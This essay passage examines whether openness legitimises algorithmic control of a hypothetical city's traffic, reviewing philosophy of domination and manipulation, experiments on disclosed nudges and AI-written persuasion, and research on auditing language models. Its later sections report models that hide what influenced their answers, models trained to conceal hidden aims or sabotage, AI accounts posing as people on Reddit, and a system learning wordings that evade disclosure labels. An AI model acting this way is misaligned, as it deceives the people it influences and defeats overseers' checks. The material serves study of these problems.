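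Nguyen chose cases with crude numerical measures because they show the problem most starkly, so we can't infer from them how common it is. He also accepts that openness about political leaders is usually appropriate, at least if power tends to corrupt them. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to shield the engineers' judgement about signal timing from public scrutiny than to shield the director's decision to charge carers four euros. It is no reason to shield the trained system, which has no professional judgement that scrutiny could undermine, although the people who choose its objective do have such judgement.

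### Wise dictators and trusted doctors

Lazar thinks the argument from medicine may prove too much, because if good results can make up for a missing explanation, they could equally make up for missing elections and appeals. Yet he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he's a dictator. An instrumentalist will deny this if the dictator will stay wise and rules better than anyone who might replace him. Lazar adds that in practice illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long, but an instrumentalist can agree with that.

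The example will therefore persuade mainly people who already think it bad in itself to be ruled without a say. But that thought is hard to dismiss, since most adults would object if their parents chose their jobs and friends for them, even if their parents chose well. Raz can explain this, because he makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves. He would then have to say why a community's roads couldn't be such a matter for the community.

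Lazar's other reply is more useful in practice. He says medicine meets his conditions for deferring to experts, since researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both doctors and patients want the patient to recover. These conditions often don't hold when people govern with computers. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will be rearrested if a judge releases him before trial. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

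The traffic system is somewhere in between. The office could try the old and new signal plans on randomly chosen days and measure everyone's trips, so it can test its results much better than the judge can. But residents have little reason to trust an office that answers to nobody, and their interests conflict, since a quieter street in one district usually means a busier one in another. Unlike a patient who can refuse to take lithium, the carer also can't opt out of the traffic system.

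### Masters who announce themselves

The opposite view starts from people who have a complaint even though their masters treat them well. Philip Pettit, from whom Schmidt borrowed the example of the sweet cupboard, argues that what matters is whether such people control their master's power to interfere with them. One of his examples of domination is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the 1870s would support him if he decided to stop her. Nora gets her way only as long as he stays in a good mood, so Pettit concludes that she isn't free.

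Suppose Torvald became completely open, and every morning truthfully told Nora which rules applied, why he had chosen them and how he would check that she kept them. She could plan her day better and would get fewer nasty surprises. But he could change the rules at lunch, and she would still have to humour him. She has always known who her master is, and knowing more about him doesn't give her any power over him. Residents of the published city are in much the same position with their director.

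Openness can still help people control a power, as Schmidt argued about nudging. But information alone can also strengthen a master's control. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) examines how openness about algorithms can work as disciplinary power, which shapes people by getting them to measure themselves against a standard. If the office published a formula for a "considerate driver" discount, the carer might rearrange her visits to earn it and eventually feel guilty on days when she didn't.

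Lazar shares many of Pettit's conclusions but doesn't rely on his theory. He thinks that nobody can eliminate the possibility of domination and that trying would be undesirable. For instance, the carer's neighbours could always gang up on her, and a police force strong enough to rule that out would be a greater danger. He also thinks the theory lumps together inequality, the risk of interference and the loss of collective self-government, which he would rather treat separately. Pettit's defenders can reply that people need only enough control to hinder and deter interference, which is achievable.

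*Non-domination and democratic legitimacy* makes the different criticism that Pettit treats democracy as a means to freedom. If that's right, the authorised city's vote is valuable because it restrains the director. Pettit would then be closer to Arneson than he seems, and they would disagree mainly about which results count.

### Wrongdoing designed away

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries about "technological management", his term for using design to make unwanted actions impossible. A vote might not remove this worry. A law against driving in the bus lane gives the carer a moral reason to keep out of it, and a fine adds a selfish one. If software in her car steers her away from the lane, neither reason affects what she does.

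Brownsword worries that a community that relies on design in this way will lose the setting in which its members act morally. When the carer is late and stays out of an empty bus lane, she does the right thing even though it delays her further. If the software keeps her out, she deserves no credit. Similarly, nobody in Lazar's Pre-Emptopolis can show that they are honest by leaving other people's property alone. Even if the designers published every line of the software, the carer would still have no decision to make.

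The people whom such design protects have a strong reply. A cyclist gains nothing from a lorry driver's chance to choose not to run her over, and she would much prefer a lorry that brakes by itself. People should probably accept the moral loss when the harm is that serious. The case against such design is stronger where breaking the rule is sometimes right. If one of the carer's clients collapses and the bus lane is the only clear road, the carer should use it and explain herself afterwards, but the software would stop her.

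### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a more thorough form of control, in which a few people in one generation, whom he called the Conditioners, use science to decide what all later generations will value. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought they handed on standards that they were also bound by, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners see values as something they manufacture, and they shape people as a poultry-keeper raises birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis concluded that rule without a belief in objective values is tyranny.

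Telling people the Conditioners' purpose wouldn't help much. If the Conditioners have brought people up to approve of their plan, people will approve when they read the published version.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is much too broad. If there are no objective values, it makes ordinary parents tyrants, because they have to teach a young child something and she has no settled values for them to respect. He also accuses Lewis of confusing creating a new person with altering an existing one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy, and you choose Bob. This is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Nor is Bob a slave, even if you knew what he would choose, because he can think for as long as he likes before choosing, and everyone's character has causes.

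Carlsmith still thinks people can shape others' values tyrannically, for example if a dictator fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. When someone influences people who already exist, he thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they're getting into and are free not to take part. He also cares about the method, and is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons directly. He thinks that even if some values were objectively true, that wouldn't entitle anyone to force them into other people's heads.

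The carer and her neighbours existed before the system sent its first message, so these tests apply to them. Disclosure would help them understand the messages but wouldn't give them a way to decline. It is also unclear which kind of method the messages are, because they consist of words, as thought experiments do, but the system selects them for their measured effect on people like the carer.

### Counsel and manipulation

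To apply Carlsmith's tests, we have to be able to tell acceptable methods from unacceptable ones. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in 2026 that nobody has yet found a principled way to distinguish advising people from manipulating them. When we say that a salesman manipulated Ahmed, we mean roughly that Ahmed's decision came from the salesman's will, not his own. Byrnes thinks this depends on imagining that Ahmed's will has no causes, when everything Ahmed wants has causes, such as his upbringing, his friends or hunger. Byrnes adds that we often choose the word by whether we like the influence, so people who admire a speech call it "inspiring" while its critics call it "manipulative".

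He considers several proposed definitions and thinks none of them solves the problem.

| An influence is manipulative if... | Byrnes's difficulty |
|---|---|
| it changes what someone would have wanted had the influencer done nothing | True information can also change what people want |
| it leads someone away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | Unlimited reflection may have no definite result, or may drive someone mad |
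| the influencer is aiming at what the person ends up wanting | A good teacher has to care what her students end up thinking, which affects what they want |
| it has unusually large effects on the person's goals | Good advice can have large effects too |
| people judge that kind of influence to be bad | A patient manipulator can gradually change people's standards |

A defender of the first definition can answer that true information usually changes people's plans, not their deeper goals. If the carer hears that the bridge is shut, she will take another road but will still want to see her client. This resolves part of the difficulty, but not for goals that people are still working out. The carer may not yet know how much she wants to keep her clients across the river, and her decision could depend on which considerations she hears first.

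Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, defends an "indifference view", on which, roughly, manipulators don't care whether their influence shows people good reasons. He prefers this to the view that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities, and uses it to explain how even disclosures about an algorithm could be manipulative. It deals with Byrnes's objection about teachers, because a teacher who wants her students to understand something does care whether she shows them good reasons. The office's messages probably are manipulative on this view, even if they are true and the office discloses everything, because the system selects them for their effect on traffic. The view still needs an account of what counts as a good reason for a person whose goals are unsettled.

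If Byrnes is right, officials would find it harder to define manipulation as a distinct wrong and ban it. But a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side, and people can tell brainwashing from advice without a definition. Byrnes also wants a definition to restrain a future AI that understands people much better than we do, which is harder than writing rules for a transport office.

Pettit's argument doesn't rely on that line. Whether residents control the director's power depends mostly on votes, courts and contracts, and they can judge this without first tracing where their wishes came from. Byrnes's argument gives them another reason to insist on control, because it is dangerous to let an office strongly influence people on its own authority if nobody can reliably check whether it is advising or manipulating them. So although his argument undermines the second view's account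 of manipulation, it supports that view's case for limiting power.

If the office can change what residents want, their satisfaction is a poor measure of its control, which is also a problem for people who judge control by its results. Raz could avoid this by saying that people's reasons depend on what is good for them, whatever they want. But then the office would need a way to find out what is good for them, and residents would have grounds to distrust its answer.

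### Locks and speed bumps

Locks and speed bumps are hard cases for the view that control can be wrong however open it is, because hardly anyone feels wronged by them. A lock on a front door removes an option, works even on people who don't know about it, and gives the people it keeps out no chance to show that they're honest. Speed bumps make fast driving unpleasant for everyone, including people who would have slowed down anyway.

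The owner has the right to decide who comes in, and a door lock controls very little else. This explains why door locks are harmless better than their visibility does. A lock hidden inside the door would be just as acceptable as a visible one. Some cities put armrests on benches to stop homeless people lying down, and people object to this even though the armrests are in plain view.

A speed bump treats all drivers alike and stays the same from week to week. Someone taking a woman in labour to hospital can still drive over it quickly, and residents can ask the council to remove it. These features meet Pettit's and Brownsword's objections better than the bump's visibility does. The traffic system lacks several of these features, because it can treat two drivers on the same road differently and change how it does so overnight. Brownsword can accept any number of speed bumps and still object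 to a city that makes every wrong turn impossible, though he would have to say how much design is too much.

### The secret city and the authorised city

An instrumentalist, who judges only by results, can't condemn the secret city just for being secret. The carer's trips take 20 minutes in both the secret and the authorised city, so if the cities never differed in any other way, the vote and the appeals panel would be a waste of money. But the invented case holds only traffic constant. Over the years a panel would correct wrong charges and voters could remove a bad director, so most instrumentalists should expect the authorised city to do better.

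Raz's conditions give less support to the secret city. The carer can't know that its office helps her, and a signal plan designed to divert her without her noticing isn't an instruction she could decide to follow. The office may help her, but by those conditions it has no authority over her. In the authorised city, she can know enough to accept the office's directions, though for Raz the vote matters less than whether following them helps her.

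Pettit would condemn the secret city even if its traffic flowed well. Its residents are worse off than Nora, who at least knows whom she has to please. He could accept the authorised city if its residents really control the scheme, but a single vote wouldn't ensure that, and the panel would also have to protect carers from a majority happy to overcharge them. Brownsword would probably worry less about the tolls, which leave drivers a choice, than about a side-street light that stays red all morning, which removes that choice even if residents voted for it.

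The authorised city's messages are harder to judge. Residents who vote on them before they start can understand what they are agreeing to, and the office could let anyone opt out, which would satisfy most of Carlsmith's tests. By the next vote, residents will have been reading the messages for years. If most of them then support the scheme, this may be because it has served them well or because the system has learned how to persuade them. If Byrnes is right, they may not be able to tell the difference.

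## Does knowing about an influence let people resist it?

Residents of the authorised city know that the office tests its messages on people like them. According to the argument from judgement, knowing this lets them discount a message or refuse to follow it. If the carer can't do either, the office has been honest with her but still decides when she leaves home on Monday. That is a problem for anyone who thinks openness makes an influence legitimate, though not for people who judge control only by its results. Researchers can test whether disclosure helps people resist.

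Many of the researchers who have tested this question worried that knowing about an influence would help people resist it. Bovens suspected that nudges work better when people are unaware of them, and in 2011 a House of Lords committee suggested that full openness might make them less effective. The researchers wanted to know whether governments could be open about nudges without weakening them.

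### Disclosed defaults

Most of the experiments concern defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked 758 people, whose average age was about 50, to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors which treatments a person wants if they are near death and too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked some boxes, choosing at random whether each person's ticks favoured prolonging life or comfort. Some people learned about this before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

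Without a warning about the default, 46.9% of answers about specific treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, favoured comfort when comfort was the default, and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 17 percentage points. With a warning, the gap was 10 points. When people learned about the default afterwards and then chose again on a blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

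Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default survived disclosure, and say that the warning may have weakened it. If the fall from 17 points to 10 is real, the warning removed about two-fifths of the effect. The default made no difference to how people answered a more general question, whether doctors should aim for a longer life or less suffering. More than three-quarters chose less suffering whatever the default was, presumably because they had firmer views about that than about dialysis. But this may not be true of people who are ill. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, studied seriously ill patients completing real directives and found that defaults had a large effect on the general goal too.

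The warning in the 2015 experiment said that a default existed, but not that anyone hoped to steer people with it. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also told people how a default was meant to affect them. In one of their seven experiments, they offered free hot chocolate to about 210 people at a university. A sign said that the drink came with whipped cream unless people asked for it without, or without cream unless they asked for it. Sometimes a second sign explained the default's purpose. With the explanation, 90% of people had cream when it was the default and 2% when it wasn't. Without the explanation, the figures were 100% and 6%.

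In another experiment, 779 people imagined renting a flat with optional upgrades. They took 8.8 upgrades on average when the rent included them unless the tenant declined, and 4.5 when the tenant had to add them. People who read an explanation of the landlord's intention took fewer of the luxury upgrades, which mainly benefited the landlord (4.9 instead of 6.1), whether they had to add upgrades or decline them. They apparently understood what the landlord wanted and acted against it, but the explanation didn't reduce the effect of including upgrades by default.

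Steffel and colleagues think this is because people compare other options with the default and first look for reasons to keep it. Knowing that someone set the default for a purpose doesn't tell them how to stop doing this. In another experiment, everyone read the disclosure, and some also wrote a short note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. Writing the note reduced the default's effect from 4.4 upgrades to 2.4. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no such effect. People needed a way of thinking about the choice, which neither the disclosure nor the extra time gave them.

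These choices cost people little or nothing, but in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran an experiment with real money. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam ten euros each and invited them to donate some of it to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Most groups saw a button suggesting a default donation of eight euros. The researchers told one group that the default might influence their decision, another that its purpose was to encourage higher donations, and a third both. The default increased donations. Disclosing its purpose, with or without its possible influence, made no significant difference, while the results for disclosing only the influence were less clear. The researchers found no evidence that disclosure made students angrier or made them feel that their freedom was threatened.

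With about 43 students in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also shows that a default can influence people on average without controlling most of them. Only 12% of all the students gave exactly eight euros, and the average donation was 2.63 euros. This fits De Marco and Douglas's view that people can resist an undisclosed nudge. If so, disclosure may fail to reduce a nudge's effect partly because the people who find it easy to resist were already resisting.

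Pooled experiments also suggest that disclosing a nudge doesn't weaken it and may strengthen it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2023), in *'Fear of the Light'?*, combined 19 studies and found that transparent and covert nudges were equally effective. Their larger analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), covered 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosure made nudges more effective at changing what people did, though it didn't change their attitudes or intentions. *Transparent by choice* likewise reports that people comply more with online defaults when whoever set them volunteers an explanation.

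A disclosure can itself persuade people. Telling them that a default is there to encourage donations to climate protection, for example, also reminds them that climate protection is a good cause. To separate this effect from the default's own, researchers need a comparison group with no default. Few studies had one, and the benefit of disclosure in the 2025 analysis was no longer significant when only those studies were counted. The analysis is also narrow, since 88% of its results come from defaults and all but two of its studies took place online or in a laboratory.

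There is reasonably good evidence that telling people about a default usually leaves most of its effect in place. This doesn't apply to every kind of environmental control. If the office publishes its tolls, the carer can work out that leaving at nine would save her two euros and decide whether that is worth it. A toll influences her mainly through facts she can weigh, whereas a default influences what she weighs first, and she may not notice this even when she knows the default exists.

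### Arguments written by AI

The carer's Sunday message is more like an argument than a ticked box. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message by GPT-4o supporting the policy and gave their views again. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

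The messages increased support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose 0.1 points more among readers told that an AI had written the message than among readers who got no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so it can't have failed because people ignored it. Older people may have been an exception, since they responded less to messages labelled as written by AI than to the same messages labelled as written by a human.

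Other research has had mixed results. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. In another, revealing the AI author made little difference when the AI had tailored messages to readers' personalities. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. People who say an argument is weak may still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that movement directly. If the result about tailored messages holds up, disclosure may do little to help people resist the carer's messages, which are also tailored.

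However, readers learn very little about how a message works from knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues used persuasive techniques based on evidence and expert endorsement, and didn't tell readers about them beforehand. Someone who finds the evidence convincing has no obvious reason to reject it after learning that a computer put it together. The experiment shows that an AI label is a weak defence against persuasion, but not what would happen if people knew the tactic or the aim.

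Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people even less information. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations about British policies or a donation to charity, some with an AI system and some with a human. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to or ask them to guess. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

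This experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped, but it suggests what a useful warning would have to contain. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can give. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a human debater's. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. People were also poor at telling which partners were misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

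If an operator truthfully announced that its system persuades people by giving them many facts, some of them false, readers still wouldn't know which facts to ignore. The limit on length and speed removed the AI's advantage without requiring readers to know anything. But the AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater, so such a limit would reduce an operator's influence without eliminating it.

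People may object to an undisclosed influence even if knowing about it wouldn't have changed its effect. In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue against their opinions, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. Some of the accounts had posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Members had asked for arguments against their views, so persuasion itself can't have been the problem. They objected that nobody had asked them to take part in an experiment, that the accounts used false identities, and that the forum's rules required people to disclose their use of AI. These are good objections even if every argument was sound, but we can't tell from them whether members who had changed their minds wanted to change them back.

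### Endorsement or inability

Loewenstein and colleagues call it "good news" that a nudge can work even when people are told about it, because governments can then be open and still help people. Steffel and colleagues found much the same thing but concluded that disclosure doesn't protect consumers. They disagree because an influence can still work after disclosure for two reasons. People may understand what it is doing and endorse it, or they may be unable to resist it.

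Suppose 300 of every 1,000 drivers would leave late on Monday without a message, and 500 would after getting one. The office then adds a label explaining the message's purpose, and 500 still leave late. The extra 200 may have decided that the office is right about the traffic. Or they may know that the office is playing on their guilt, and feel guilty anyway. Some may not care enough to think about it. The traffic counts would be the same in all three cases.

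Steffel and colleagues have two good reasons to think their participants were often unable to resist. First, people should be less willing to follow a default if they know it serves someone else, but in one experiment the default worked just as well when the landlord admitted he wanted a tax break as when he said he wanted to help the environment. Second, writing the notes cut the effect of a disclosed default by nearly half, which suggests that people wouldn't have made many of those choices if they had considered both options evenly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the flats were imaginary and people may not have thought the choice was worth much effort. Writing the notes might also have influenced their choices in some other way.

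Asking people whether they approve of their choices won't show whether they can resist an influence they know about, because the influence may have caused the approval. Comparing randomly chosen groups is more informative. The office could send messages to one group of 1,000 drivers and not to another, then stop the messages and give both groups the same full explanation, including its reasons for wanting people to leave late. It could then compare when the two groups left the following Monday.

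| Leaving late in the group that got messages | Leaving late in the group that didn't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | People agree with the office's reasons once they know them |
| 300 | 300 | People had been acting against their own judgement and can now stop |
| 500 | 300 | The messages still affect people's choices despite the explanation |

People were randomly assigned to get the messages or not, so the two groups should have much the same needs and values. If a full explanation let people choose for themselves again, the two groups' answers should converge.

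In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, the two groups' choices converged only partly after people learned about the defaults and filled in a blank form. Among people who had started with the comfort default, 46.9% chose comfort before and 47.3% after. Among those who had started with the life-prolonging default, the share choosing comfort rose from 30.2% to 36.3%. Some people in this second group seem to have undone an influence they didn't endorse, although the blank form may have helped as much as the explanation did. The remaining gap of 11 points is hard to explain as agreement with the default, because everyone knew that defaults had been assigned by chance and that other people had got the opposite one. But people had filled in the first form only a little earlier, so they may have wanted to be consistent or not bothered to think again.

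A second way to tell whether people endorse an influence or just can't resist it is to let them stop it. Someone who can't resist a message when she reads it may still be able to decline to receive any more, just as Pettit's man who can't resist sweets can give away the key to the cupboard. If many residents refused further messages, that would be good evidence that they didn't endorse them. If few refused, that would be weaker evidence of endorsement, because residents keep getting messages unless they act, and many may leave things as they are. The office should instead ask everyone to answer yes or no, with neither answer selected in advance. It can't give each driver this choice about a retimed traffic light, because the light affects everyone driving through the junction.

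Researchers can also check whether people later return to their original views. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. People may have forgotten the arguments, so the decline doesn't show that they thought them over and rejected them. To tell rejection from forgetting, researchers would have to explain the influence to a random half of the participants and see whether that half changed back sooner.

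None of these experiments combined an active choice about whether to continue, a fresh decision after a full explanation, and a follow-up months later. Loewenstein and colleagues came closest, but they gave participants the second form straight after the first. Gallegos and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study only after the last measurement.

Steffel and colleagues measured what people thought of whoever set the default. Participants rated the landlord's behaviour as more ethical if he explained the default's effect before they chose than if he explained it afterwards (5.0 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to deal with him again, even when he wanted the tax break. Being open improved his reputation without reducing his influence. If the same is true of the transport office, publishing its methods could increase its perceived legitimacy without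 helping residents resist.

### When the system learns from the label

All these experiments tested something fairly short and fixed, such as one default, one message or one conversation on each topic, but the traffic system could send the carer a message every week for years and learn from her responses. She might get better at resisting, as people do with some sales tricks. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend research on whether repeated conversations sustain or add to AI's effects.

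The system might also learn to get around the disclosure. Suppose it has 100 wordings that are equally effective without a label, and a label explaining their purpose halves the effect of 90 and doesn't change the other ten. Researchers who tested wordings at random would find that the label reduces their effect by 45% on average, and the office could truthfully publish this figure. But if training rewards the system for keeping cars off the road, it will learn to use mostly the ten wordings that the label doesn't weaken. After a few months, the label might give residents almost no protection. Nobody would need to tell the system to evade the label, and the result would be close to the situation in Armstrong's argument, where openness doesn't limit what an operator can get people to believe.

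To find out whether this is happening, the office would have to keep testing the label on its current messages. Each month, it could remove the label for a small random group and compare their journeys with everyone else's. If the two groups behaved the same, residents would know that the label wasn't changing what people did. To find out whether that was because people agreed, they would still need the comparison between people who had received messages and people who hadn't.

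## Can the aims of a trained system be disclosed?

A label on the carer's message can explain its purpose only if the office knows that purpose. In the experiments on disclosure, researchers had set up the influences they disclosed, so they knew what the influences were for. The office in the unexplained city, by contrast, knows its published objective and what it rewarded in training, but not the trained system's aim, meaning what the system actually pursues.

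Sceptics expect this ignorance to last, but many AI researchers hope to end it with better tools. They have tried reading what systems write about their own reasons, having auditors search for hidden aims, and examining systems' internal activity. Nearly all of this work concerns language models, so it applies better to the part of the traffic system that writes messages than to the part that times the signals.

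### What a model writes about its reasons

Many recent language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If this text reliably gave the real reasons for an answer, the office could publish it, and the carer could read why the system mentioned her frail clients.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me*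 (Young, 2026). When training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That result is the most worrying for the transport office, because its system also learned its methods by being rewarded for results.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, but this doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', his criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies.

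The rates also depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgments. Young's main method used another AI model to judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint, and it found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. A second method, which searched for telltale words and used a panel of models only for doubtful cases, gave a rate of 97.3%. A chain of thought can mention the professor without revealing that his opinion determined the answer.

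*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems possible. A student who hears that a professor favours one answer might look at it again, find a good argument for it and write down only that argument, which may be what convinced her. But someone who wanted to know how to influence her would also need to know about the professor. Similarly, the public needs to know what influences a system that steers them.

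What people can learn also depends on which text they see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of models' chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the transport office stored the reasoning but sent residents only the final messages, an inspector with access to the reasoning could discover much that the carer couldn't.

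Researchers can also ask a model about its aims. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have concealed habits, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models were trained on documents that described the habit, and others on example conversations that displayed it. When testers pressed them, the models trained on documents revealed the habit in about 51% of responses, compared with about 9% for those trained on examples. After further training to keep the habit secret, both rates fell to 2% or less. The 9% figure is the most relevant to the unexplained city. Nobody gave the traffic system a description of its strategy or trained it to keep a secret, so it may have no description to report.

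This source of information may also be shrinking. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes a September 2026 OpenAI statement that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, shows a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would follow OpenAI's design and take it further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard. If he is right that a standard would help, the barrier results partly from what companies choose to build.

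### Searching for a planted aim

Auditors can check a model's statements rather than trust them. To test how well this works, researchers give a model a secret aim and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four teams tried to find a language model's hidden aim. Companies often train language models with reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. The game compared black-box access, which lets auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box access, which also lets them examine its internal workings. Three of the four teams found the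 hidden aim.

Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers repeated the game with AI investigators, which can start afresh for as many runs as needed. A single investigator found the aim 13% of the time, and a group that pooled its findings found it 42% of the time. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to success, and residents couldn't do either without the operator's help. The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigators, so these rates may be too high.

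*AuditBench* tested a wider range of cases, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden habits. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine every model many times. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best extra tool, which gets the model to continue pieces of raw text instead of replying in a chat. The hardest models to investigate had learned their habits from examples and then had the stronger training in secrecy. The investigator succeeded with these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points over conversation alone.

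In these tests, tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. So auditors may not always need white-box access, although even the raw-text tool requires more access than an ordinary chat window provides. But Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The access auditors need seems to depend on what they are looking for and how the model learned it.

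Allowing ten guesses also makes success look more useful than it would be in practice. If an auditor gave the city a list of ten possible aims, only one of them correct, the city would still have to find out which one. Some tools in *AuditBench* led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating those claims.

Residents would probably care most about what they could conclude from a clean report. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 systems like theirs have a hidden aim, and auditors never report one that isn't there. The table shows how many of the systems that pass an audit would have a hidden aim.

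| Hidden aims that auditors find | Systems that pass | Of these, systems with a hidden aim | Chance that a system that passed has a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 956 | 156 | 16% |
| 58% | 884 | 84 | 10% |
| 90% | 820 | 20 | 2% |

The chance was 20% before the audit, so residents learn very little from an audit as weak as the one in the first row. An office could truthfully publish "independent auditors found no hidden aim" in all three rows. To interpret the statement, residents would need to know how often the same auditors, using the same methods, find planted aims.

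Audits work better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models are a small sample, and the traffic system could mistreat carers in ways less conspicuous than sabotage.

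### Reading a model's internal activity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to detect concepts that a model is using but not writing down. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The method, called the Jacobian lens, translates one of these lists into words.

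To build the lens for a layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in that layer's numbers would alter the numbers in the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. The effect varies from one text to another, so they average it over a thousand texts. This gives them a grid of numbers, *J*. If *h* is the list of numbers in the layer they want to read, multiplying it by *J* gives a rough stand-in for what the final layer would contain:

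*h*(final) ≈ *J* × *h*

The model's last step converts its final layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers apply that step to *J* × *h* and take the highest-scoring words. Because of the averaging, these tend to be words that the model is ready to produce in many contexts, including words it never writes in this one.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it in the model's intermediate processing. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". So the lens had found a pattern that the model was using to work out its answer.

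The researchers then tried the lens on the model with the chocolate recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words as the model began its replies, even when the question was simple arithmetic, such as 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older version of the technique detected neither word on the recipe questions or the arithmetic.

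This is impressive, but an auditor who saw only "reward" and "bias" would know where to look next, not that the model was adding chocolate to recipes to get a higher score from a scoring program. The researchers accept that the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. If it found "carer", "guilt" and "bridge" in the traffic system, an auditor couldn't tell whether the system was exploiting the carer's guilt or avoiding doing so. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word.

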